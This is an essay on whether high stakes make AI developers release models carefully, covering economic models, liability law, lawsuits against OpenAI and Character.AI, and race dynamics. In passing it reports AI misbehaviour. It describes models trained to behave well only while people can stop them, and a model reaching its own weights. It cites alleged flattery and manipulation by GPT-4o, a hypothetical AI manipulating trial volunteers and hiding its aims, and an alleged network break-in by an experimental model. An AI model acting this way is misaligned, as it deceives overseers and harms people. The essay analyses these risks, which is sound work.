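# Will the Stakes of AI Make Developers Careful About Releasing It?

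## The claim and the ways an AI model is distributed

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, called frontier models. Each of these companies, the developers, decides who may use its models and on what terms. Distribution, or release, means giving people outside the company access to a model in any form. A release brings in customers and money, and it can give millions of people a useful tool. But a model may also help a criminal break into computer systems or give a sick person dangerous advice, and some researchers think that a much more capable one could escape human control and cause human extinction.

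Some people find reassurance in the size of that danger. Their argument has four steps:

1. The stakes are high, both for the developer and its people (the private stakes) and for everyone else (the public stakes).
2. Developers see this, and so do the societies in which they work.
3. Both have the means to act. A developer can test, restrict, postpone or withdraw a model, and governments, courts, customers and staff can press it to do so.
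4. Developers will therefore distribute their models with care.

Some evidence supports the second step. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, reported that Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, puts the chance of human extinction through AI at "not zero". However, staff may come to such views late, mostly after models have become more capable. Google DeepMind used to ask its researchers what had changed their minds about safety. Rohin Shah, who leads the laboratory's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks), described the answers to Robert Wiblin in a December 2025 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. With about one exception, the researchers named an advance in what models could do, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

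In the weak version of the conclusion, the stakes make developers test more and hold back more than they would if little were at risk. In the strong version, the stakes make them careful enough that no developer runs a larger risk than the public would accept. Evidence for the weak version is easy to mistake for evidence for the strong one. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) addresses the possibility that developers take too little care by proposing licensing, under which regulators could block a deployment that poses more risk than society is willing to accept.

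Suppose a release brings the developer a gain of G and, with probability p, a disaster that causes it a loss of L. A developer that weighs only its own interests will release whenever G is greater than p × L, so its ceiling on the probability of disaster is G/L. The public's ceiling depends on its own gain and loss. The strong version of the claim holds only if the developer's ceiling is no higher than the public's. For most accidents it is higher, because outsiders bear most of the damage. Extinction is a special case, because the developer's staff would die along with everyone else. Even then, a founder has reason to accept a higher risk of death than a typical member of the public does, because the founder stands to gain far more from a successful release.

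Katja Grace gave an example of this kind in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). Someone must either deploy the largest model yet or cancel the project, and thinks there is a 1% chance that this model threatens humanity. They value humanity's future a great deal, but less than ten times as much as their own career. The expected loss from deploying is therefore less than a tenth of their career, while cancelling would seriously damage it. So a person who sincerely dreads extinction deploys the model. If they also believe that somebody else would soon deploy a similar one, the case for holding back is even weaker.

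### Forms of distribution

Developers can distribute an AI model in several ways. The main ones differ in who can use the model and how much control the developer keeps.

| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems | Stop using it at any time |
| Limited access | A chosen group of vetted users | Change the terms, or cut off any user |
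| General release | Any customer, through a service the developer runs | Change the service or withdraw it |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model file | Nothing: it cannot recall or alter the copies |

The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them has the model, so publishing them is the only irreversible choice in the table. The developer loses control just as completely if someone steals a copy. The other forms are reversible only in that the developer can end access, since it cannot undo a fraud or break-in that the model has already assisted.

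Repairing a model that is already in service is also hard. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a single set of weights has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it handles, and that a change that improves one can unexpectedly make others worse. Google DeepMind therefore responds to most problems after launch by adjusting filters outside the model, which are quick to update but cannot solve everything.

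The table includes internal deployment because some of the danger arises there, although it is not distribution, since no outsider gets access. Shah thinks a model with goals its makers did not intend could do more damage inside the company than outside, because inside it has more permissions and may be able to reach its own weights. A developer that is very cautious about what it gives customers could still be careless about how it uses its models internally.

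### What careful distribution looks like

Intentions are hard to observe from outside. Conduct is easier, and five kinds of conduct would be signs of care:

1. The developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and faults before it gives outsiders access.
2. It matches access to the risks it finds, so that a more dangerous model goes to fewer people or goes out with stronger safeguards.
3. It widens access in steps, with enough time between them for problems to surface.
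4. It reports openly on its tests, including the results that embarrass it.
5. It stops when something looks wrong, by postponing the release, narrowing access or withdrawing the model.

Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. Publishing a report costs a developer little, whereas cancelling a launch means losing revenue and perhaps customers, so a cancellation is better evidence that caution can outweigh profit. Cancellations are also the hardest sign to count, because a developer may shelve a model without telling anyone. With open weights, a developer can no longer widen access gradually or stop the release once it has published the file, so it has to rely entirely on the testing it did beforehand.

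### The optimists of 2019

Much of the reasoning behind the claim appears in interviews that AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, held in 2019 with researchers who were relatively optimistic about safety. One of them was Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. His main reason for optimism in *Conversation with Rohin Shah* was that he expected AI to improve gradually. Systems would then fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers would learn from those failures and correct the causes. Shah also expected the institutions building AI to be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else.

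The interviewers asked whether competition would override this. Shah thought the usual comparison with nuclear weapons was misleading, because a nuclear threat works when one side can hurt the other, whereas an AI catastrophe would also destroy whoever caused it. Shah later used game theory to make the same point in the newsletter *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, arguing that racing a little faster brings a little more power but also a little more risk of extinction. This is a bad trade for every racer, so the equilibrium is for all of them to be cautious. Shah said the argument would be weaker if the risk is real but some of those involved do not believe in it, or if a small lead brings an enormous prize.

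Shah's estimate of roughly 90% is more widely known than the reasoning behind it. It was the chance that advanced AI systems would not cause human extinction by working against people in pursuit of their own goals, supposing that longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) did nothing further about it. It left out people using AI as a weapon and a slow drift in which humans hand the economy over to machines. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) described it more broadly, as the chance that AI systems "will be safe without additional intervention". Shah wrote in a comment under Bergal's post that on another day the answer might have been 80% or 95%. The estimate also depended heavily on progress being gradual. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, Shah's tentative guess was about a 70% chance of doom.

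The 90% depends partly on how careful developers will be and partly on guesses about the pace of progress and how well people will understand the systems they build, so it is not an estimate of developers' care alone. It also fits the strong version of the claim poorly, because the other 10% is the chance of extinction, a much higher risk than any aviation authority would accept when licensing an aircraft.

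In the interview with 80,000 Hours six years later, Shah was still optimistic and expected people to foresee many of the problems and act on them. But Shah did not consider the good behaviour of current models much evidence for this optimism, because the hard part would be overseeing systems whose reasoning people could not follow, and such systems did not yet exist.

Adam Gleave, another Berkeley doctoral student, had less confidence in the people involved. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, Gleave said the research community had "almost gotten obsessed with producing flashy results" and paid little attention to reliability. Aircraft engineers care a great deal about safety, and their early designs still have accidents. AI researchers lacked that tradition of caring about safety, and Gleave doubted that they would put much effort into reliable systems until they faced really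 strong outside or commercial pressure. Gleave offered self-driving cars as a counterexample, saying they had a reasonably good safety record because anyone can see what happens when one goes wrong.

Gleave's estimates reflect this mixture. Gleave saw a 20–30% chance that developers would solve the safety problem by default unless they were "completely careless", and about a 10% chance that the problem was so hard that nothing would help. Gleave also estimated a 60–70% chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm if there were no separate safety movement. That last figure is not comparable with Shah's, because a significant risk of harm is a much lower bar than extinction. Gleave adds a condition to the argument, which is that developers take care when the danger is visible and somebody outside insists that they do.

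### Fixing a fault or patching it

The optimistic account depends on what developers do after a failure, which Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, identified as a main point of dispute. In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Bergal (2020) reports that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with a much more pessimistic view of AI, generally expect developers to have an incentive to "hack around and redeploy". On this view, a developer that finds a fault will suppress the symptom and release the system again without fixing the cause. The next, more capable system then inherits the fault, and developers learn only how to hide small failures that were supposed to make them more careful.

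Shah knew the objection and could not say why intuitions differed so much. In reply, Shah offered the example of fairness. Once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups worse than others, a large body of research on the problem followed. This is reasonable evidence that such problems get attention, but weaker evidence that they get fixed, because researching a fault does not remove it from products. One reader of Shah's newsletter answered that machine learning has a strong culture of applying random fixes until something seems to work.

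Bergal noticed that little of this was technical. Economists or sociologists may be better placed to say whether companies repair a product properly when a quick patch would be more profitable, and Bergal suggested looking at cases where people in technology had corrected faults against their short-term interest. Shah and Paul Christiano, another interviewee, both said that evidence of how institutions handle such problems could change their minds.

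One version of the optimistic case depends less on developers' characters. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Want to win the AGI race?* that nobody will be able to deploy a model across the economy without reliable assurance that it will not break the law, so a company that wants to win has to solve safety first. A comment on the essay argued that the pressure would come less from customers than from governments, the press and industry standards, which together would make it nearly impossible to release a very powerful model that does not do what its makers intend. That requires governments, the press and the people who set industry standards to all recognize the danger in time and be able to tell which models are unsafe.

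### Racing through a minefield

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubted that commercial incentives would make developers careful enough or that the dangers would be easy to detect. In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), he compared developers to runners crossing mined ground. Each runner hopes to finish first, but running faster makes stepping on a mine more likely, and a single mine could endanger all of them. Stopping doesn't solve the problem, because a less cautious runner may then finish first.

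Karnofsky listed steps that cautious developers might take to address this, and observed that normal commercial incentives do not encourage many of them. A business needs reasonable protection against hackers, but rarely the security to withstand a determined state, which the weights of a dangerous model would need. Rivals could agree to slow down together, but markets do not produce such agreements by themselves, and antitrust law may stand in the way. Shareholders might even sue an ordinary company for keeping a profitable but dangerous model off the market. Karnofsky feared that these obstacles would matter even if a safe system took only 10% more effort than a dangerous one, because some of the many competitors might still not make that effort.

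Karnofsky also answered the idea that unsafe models will not sell. Making a system safe enough to sell, he argued, may take much less work than making it safe. A developer can satisfy customers by training away any bad behaviour it observes, but the same training may teach the model to behave well only while people are able to stop it. The market can reward developers only for the absence of visible faults. This seems the most serious difficulty for the claim, because it applies even to a developer who wants to be careful.

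By July 2025 Karnofsky had joined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and had a large financial stake in it through marriage to one of its founders. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky disagreed that AI competitors would all slow down if they could agree to. Too many of them, Karnofsky said, do not want to slow down at all, because some do not believe in the risks and others may not mind them. If that is right, the argument from high stakes fails at its second step, and one of Shah's two conditions for worrying more has been met. The belief is also convenient for someone at a company that has chosen to keep racing. Asked how far the world was from a rational response to AGI, Karnofsky put humanity "pretty close to a 0" on a scale from 0 to 10, but gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if people stayed reckless,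 so a good outcome would not prove that anyone had been careful.

The public stakes include a model's benefits as well as its dangers, so people also lose out when a developer delays a safe and useful system. Developers kept deploying AI while researchers worked on fairness, and Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the unfairness. Karnofsky, too, would let most technologies go ahead and deal with problems as they arise, but makes an exception for AI because of what it might become. Even for AI, Karnofsky's list of cautious actions includes deploying models rapidly once they are safe, since they could find and close security holes before someone else's dangerous model exploits them. A quick release is therefore not careless in itself, but any developer can use this argument as an excuse. Karnofsky warned that a company could easily persuade itself that its own systems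 are safer than its rivals' and that it should go ahead.

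## What a developer loses when a release goes wrong

A developer with a finished model can usually make the launch safer by waiting. It can test for longer, repair some of the faults it finds and strengthen the filters around the model. Waiting costs money, though, because nobody pays for a model they cannot use yet. A developer that weighs only its own interests will wait if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the chance of an accident if the developer releases now, p₁ is the chance after the extra work, L is the loss the developer would itself suffer in an accident, and C is what the delay costs it. L includes compensation, fines, lost customers and the fall in the company's value. Delay benefits the developer only to the extent that the extra work lowers the chance of an accident. If a model is dangerous but further work would make it no safer, the developer gains nothing by delaying and must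 either release it as it is or give it up.

### Harm that falls on other people

L is usually much smaller than the total harm, because much of the damage falls on people who had no part in the developer's decision. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer, though they neither built nor bought the model.

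Suppose an accident would do $500 billion of harm, and the developer would bear 20% of it. Further testing would cut the probability of an accident from 2% to 1%, but the delay would cost $2 billion.

| | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in an accident | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| Expected saving from further testing | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Cost of delay | $2 billion | $2 billion |
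| Better choice | Release now | Wait |

The developer judges the risk correctly and still releases the model. It would wait only if it expected to bear more than 40% of the harm.

Making the developer pay for all the harm would solve the problem in this example, but not for the largest accidents. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they put into it, and victims can collect only what the company has. Suppose the accident would do $10 trillion of harm and the law makes the developer responsible for all of it, but the company has only $150 billion to lose. Further testing would then save the developer an expected $1.5 billion, less than the $2 billion cost of delay, so it releases, even though testing would save society an expected $100 billion. Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, greater harm gives the company no further financial reason to be careful.

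The example also assumes that delay costs only the developer. If users would lose another $4 billion by waiting for a useful model, the total cost of delay is $6 billion, and society is better off with an immediate release. A developer liable for the full $500 billion would then wait too long, because it would count all of the harm but only part of the benefit of releasing immediately. But some of the developer's $2 billion may be sales that go to a rival, which is a much smaller loss to society than to the developer.

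### An economic model of the release decision

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models this problem more fully, with one developer and N households. The developer chooses how far its algorithm will go beyond existing ones, and the further it goes, the less anyone knows about the harm it might do. The developer can then sell the algorithm to everyone at once or try it on a small group first, and can withdraw it later if the results are bad.

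Write v for what a user will pay, after allowing for any harm the user expects to suffer personally, and h for the expected harm that each additional user causes to each person in the economy. The developer suffers from this outside harm only as one person among N + 1, so it releases whenever v is greater than h. Society gains from a release only when v is greater than (N + 1) × h. This produces three ranges:

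- When h is below v/(N + 1), the developer releases the algorithm to everyone, and society would want it to.
- When h lies between v/(N + 1) and v, the developer still releases to everyone, although society would be better off with a trial first.
- When h is above v, the developer runs a trial without anyone having to make it do so.

The same ranges apply to withdrawal after the trial. In the middle range, the developer keeps selling a product that does more harm than good. The weak version of the claim has some support, since a large enough danger makes a selfish developer careful. But with millions of households, v/(N + 1) is a tiny fraction of v, so the middle range is very wide.

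The result depends on the generous assumptions that the developer has no competitors, can always withdraw the product (which rules out open weights), and can learn something about the harm from a trial on a handful of people. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues consider small trials that sometimes reveal nothing about the harm. If this happens often enough, a developer may take an all-or-nothing approach and either keep the algorithm off the market or release it to everybody. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes developers will widen access in steps, because a small trial is likely to miss a rare catastrophe.

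If users foresee that a product will harm them, they will pay less for it, which gives the developer a reason to prevent the harm. If they overlook the harm, the developer can charge the full price and loses nothing. Economists call such overlooked harm to oneself an internality. A plausible example is a lonely teenager who comes to depend on a chatbot.

Guerreiro and colleagues compare several remedies. A tax equal to the damage done would align the developer's interests with society's if the developer could always pay it. If the tax cannot exceed the developer's revenue, the developer again releases too readily. A tax on expected damage, due at release, avoids this problem because whenever it would take all the revenue, both the developer and society prefer no release. But someone has to estimate the damage beforehand, and developers may be more optimistic than the regulator. A tax that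 corrected for their optimism would have to depend on what they privately believe, and they could lower it by pretending to be worried.

The economists therefore favour compulsory trials followed by government approval, much as for medicines. The regulator then makes the right decision about each finished algorithm, but developers may still build riskier algorithms than society would choose. The regulator could in theory prevent this by threatening to reject every design except the ideal one. But once a developer has built a different algorithm that is useful, rejecting it would do more harm than good, so developers would not believe the threat. The regulator would also need computing power and expertise, most of which is in the private sector.

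Releasing an algorithm more cautiously can allow more ambitious innovation. In one numerical example, the developer chooses an innovation level of 0.6 and releases at once. A planner who had to release at once would choose only 0.16, but one who could run a trial first would choose 10.7, because the trial would let the planner withdraw a bad algorithm before most people had used it.

### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

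In the United States, people injured by an AI system can already sue, usually for negligence. They have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil considers negligence law far too weak. If a developer runs all the usual tests and someone still gets around the safeguards to run a huge internet scam, the developer will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. After a car accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Weil expects them to treat AI the same way and never ask whether a developer should have released the model at all.

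Weil wants courts to apply strict liability instead, as they do to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Such people must pay for the harm the danger causes even if they took every reasonable precaution. This would give developers a reason to go beyond standard practice, which matters in a field where nobody yet knows what adequate practice is. In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that a developer should share liability if its failure to follow best practices contributed materially to a catastrophe. Weil replied that even the best available practices might not make a model safe, in which case the responsible choice would be not to release it.

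Even under strict liability, a company can't pay more than it has, and nobody can sue after extinction. Weil proposes adding punitive damages for near misses. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might fail to find enough volunteers and manipulate people into taking part, and some of them might suffer severe side effects. The company could afford to compensate them. But the deception suggests that a more capable system might have hidden its aims until it could do far more damage, so under Weil's proposal the court would also charge the company for having run that larger risk.

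Whether this works depends on how common such warnings are. If a company can pay at most $100 billion and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, damages can cover a catastrophe that does up to $100 trillion of harm. With ten near misses for every catastrophe, they can cover only $1 trillion. Weil accepts that if warnings turn out to be rare, AI may need something like the approval process for medicines. The proposal therefore relies on the same assumption as much of the optimism of 2019, that AI will fail in small ways first.

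van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, see lawsuits as a useful addition to regulation and a poor replacement for it. American courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once it has left the manufacturer's hands. A final judgment can take years or even decades, and most parties settle before a court has clarified the law. The prospect of protracted litigation can still influence a company, but it gives little guidance on how much testing is enough.

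They also point out that the effect of liability depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. The companies most eager to release may therefore be the ones most optimistic about their models, whether or not those models are the safest. This is a form of Karnofsky's worry about self-persuasion. Higher damages would not fix it, because if a developer believes that p₀ is practically zero, the left side of the inequality is practically zero too, whatever L is.

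Under negligence law, a company may also prefer not to know about its product's dangers, because tests that reveal a danger create a written record that a victim's lawyers can later use to show the company was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, treat such work as evidence of care, or introduce strict liability for certain risks, under which the victim would not need to prove carelessness.

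The most common objection to strict liability is that it would slow down useful innovation. Weil replies that it would hold back only releases whose expected harm rivals their benefits, and that society should want those held back. But developers cannot charge for all the good their models do, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, so strict liability could also stop some releases that are worth the risk. Weil concedes that liability does little to encourage safety research that benefits every company, that it is hard to apply to harms such as election interference, and that strict liability in one country may drive developers abroad.

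Insurance could turn a remote threat of lawsuits into a regular premium, which would be higher for careless developers. It would help most if the law required developers to insure against damages larger than they could pay from their own assets. But insurers normally cap what they will pay, and they may be unable to price a risk that has no precedent.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after confiding in ChatGPT for months, sued its maker, OpenAI, in California. They claimed wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They alleged that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

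| Date | Legal pressure | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | | Added reminders to take a break |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raine family sued | Promised better safeguards the same day |
| September 2025 | | Introduced parental controls |
| November 2025 | Seven more users or families sued | |
| June 2026 | Florida sued, and a coalition of states was investigating | |
| August 2026 | | Launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers |
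| October 2026 | Nine more states sued | |

Most of the changes came after the Raine suit, but it is hard to say how many the suit caused. Field (2025) reported in The Verge that OpenAI first responded to press coverage of the death with a brief statement of sympathy, and published its plans only after a public backlash. A week later the company announced that parental controls were coming. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT after teen suicide lawsuit*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the work "has already been underway". That is plausible, since few companies could design such a feature in a week. The suit and the bad publicity may mainly have led OpenAI to announce and finish the controls sooner.

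OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the teen version as building on existing parental controls, special rules for how models treat minors and a system that estimates users' ages. OpenAI automatically puts users who appear to be under 18 into this version. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) had already reported the states' investigation when OpenAI announced the teen version. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) noted that the age estimates and automatic protections still had limits.

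All of these are repairs to a product that millions of people were already using, so they are much weaker evidence about whether the threat of a lawsuit makes a developer postpone a launch. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs in the seven November suits allege that OpenAI knowingly released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it flattered and manipulated people.

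The state suits are larger. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general sued separately, using the same lawyers and long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, fed delusions and helped with violence or suicide. They also accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), OpenAI said it had built protections for children and would keep improving them.

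*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that the states rely mainly on consumer protection law, so the outcome may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about ChatGPT. This is an awkward way to encourage careful release, because a company can reduce its legal exposure either by making a safer product or by promising less. Frankness can even count against it, since the states cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident in July 2026. In that incident, an experimental OpenAI model allegedly broke into several computer networks, including that of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Van der Merwe and colleagues foresaw that a company's record of risks could become evidence against it.

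Texas followed with its own lawsuit on October 23, making broader demands. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, reports that the state wants up to $10,000 for each violation, a ban on minors using ChatGPT, and a court-appointed expert who would have to approve new models. The last demand would subject OpenAI alone to roughly the approval system that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. Texas also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, which would put at risk some of the wealth that limited liability normally protects.

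Legal pressure on a developer does not always match the size of the danger. When Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sued OpenAI, he was in a close race for the US Senate. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Elon Musk, who owns a competitor of OpenAI, was helping to fund Paxton's campaign. The allegations may still be true, but these circumstances suggest that a developer's chance of being sued depends partly on who opposes it.

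The states are modeling their suits on their litigation against the social media company Meta, which 42 attorneys general sued in 2023 for making its products addictive to children. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger protections and a settlement worth up to $18 billion. Paying that much would hurt OpenAI, but it is only about 1.3% of the $1.4 trillion that Texas says the company is worth. The case also took almost three years, and an AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. So far the suits seem to give developers more reason to fix known faults in consumer products than to delay a frontier model whose worst effects nobody has seen.

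### Character.AI runs out of money

Smaller companies have less money to lose, but they can lose all of it. Character.AI offers chatbots that act as companions or fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and the company announced new safety measures the same day. In December, after two families in Texas had sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. These changes did not end the criticism, and more families sued. A year after the first suit, the company went further and said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

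In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle with several families. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that other states would follow, partly because Kentucky's outside law firm had helped lead litigation over opioids and social media.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company said the service would continue, but the accounts and data of under-18s would not go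 to the buyer. The lawsuits may not have been the only cause of the failure, since companion chatbots are expensive to run and have many competitors.

The case supports the idea that a developer can lose its whole business after releasing a harmful product, but it also shows how limited liability weakens that threat. Anyone with an unpaid claim against a bankrupt company has to share what is left with its other creditors, and a buyer in a bankruptcy sale can usually take the assets free of most old debts. In August 2024, two months before the first suit, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a licence and hired Character.AI's founders, and much of that money went to shareholders. The people who had decided how to build and release the product had therefore mostly been able to collect their reward before the families sued. The families could also pursue Google, which was a defendant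 too.

### Why self-driving cars are different

In 2019, Adam Gleave gave the self-driving car as a counterexample, since anyone can see its failures. Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, later became a test case. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

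Within about three weeks of the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

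Damages and fines played a small part in this. The two main federal penalties, both for failing to report the crash properly, came to $2 million. Cruise suffered more from losing permission to operate, and with it the trust of regulators and its parent company. Regulators could take Cruise's cars off the road without waiting for a jury, so the comparison is only partly about liability.

Even so, Cruise was not careful enough beforehand, although the danger was visible and traceable. After one of its cars collided with a fire engine in August 2023, California asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet, but the company still planned to expand to other cities. The system was better at stopping the company after a serious injury than at preventing one. This may be tolerable for a car that injures one person at a time.

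With a chatbot, tracing the harm to its maker is much harder. A car's sensors record the collision, and the company that runs the car is easy to identify. When a user commits a crime after talking to ChatGPT, OpenAI can argue that it could not have foreseen the crime. It has done so in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. In that case there is at least a record of the conversations. If a criminal uses a model to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which company made it.

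## How competition changes the choice to be careful

For a developer with no rivals, the cost of waiting is mostly lost sales. A developer with rivals may also lose its place in the market, and how much it loses depends on whether the others wait too. Suppose two developers each have a model that is almost ready, and each must either finish testing it or rush it out. The numbers are what each outcome is worth to them, minus the accident losses they expect to bear themselves.

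| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | Developer 6, rival 6 | Developer 2, rival 8 |
| Developer rushes | Developer 8, rival 2 | Developer 3, rival 3 |

If the rival is careful, rushing brings the developer 8 instead of 6. If the rival rushes, rushing brings 3 instead of 2. The developer therefore does better by rushing in either case, and so does the rival. Both rush and get 3 each, although each would have got 6 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer has misjudged the danger. A promise from the rival to be careful would not help, because a developer that believed the promise would still gain 2 by rushing.

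Now suppose that anyone who rushes loses 3, through a fine, damages or customers who leave. A lone rusher gets 5, less than the 6 it would get by being careful. If both rush, each gets 0, and either could get 2 by being careful instead. Being careful is now the better choice whatever the rival does, and any penalty above 2 would have the same effect. If the penalty works, both developers get 6 without incurring it, so even selfish developers have a reason to welcome a rule that binds them all.

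Developers also compete again with each new generation of models, which can make being careful the better choice even without a penalty. Suppose each developer is careful until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later round. The first to rush gains an extra 2 once but loses 3 in every later round, so rushing is not worthwhile if each round matters at least 40% as much as the one before. But a rival may not notice skipped tests right away. If it takes two rounds to notice, the threshold rises to about 63%. The arrangement fails if one release could win the race for good, which is one of the conditions that would weaken Shah's argument for caution.

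### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race of exactly that kind, in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.
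4. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

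In the first case, the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster without gaining anything. The expected gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

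If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take greater risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety is the gap between it and the second team, divided by e. With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
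|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and more teams and more information usually do. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal (high μ) and teams know only their own capability. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. When μ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, although it is safest for them to know no team's capability, including their own.

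Frontier developers publish their models' test scores and watch each other closely, so the last column probably fits their situation best. The information in the model concerns capability, so this result is not a reason for secrecy about safety. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

Shah hopes that racers will hold back because a catastrophe would destroy them too, which amounts to believing that e is small. A small e lowers the risk, but less than one might expect. If teams think a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing to a successful rival, e is 0.1. With five teams, μ at 2 and all capabilities known, the chance of disaster is still about 12%. The leader is usually far enough ahead to be safe, but when the race is close it cuts its precautions to stay in front.

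### When danger slows both developers

A newer model gives more support to the view that high stakes will make developers careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop their technology while knowledge about safety advances at its own speed. Whenever the technology gets ahead of that knowledge, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. They race if the risk is low. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and both firms can develop at the pace of safety knowledge. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, and the firms' expectations of each other may decide which one occurs.

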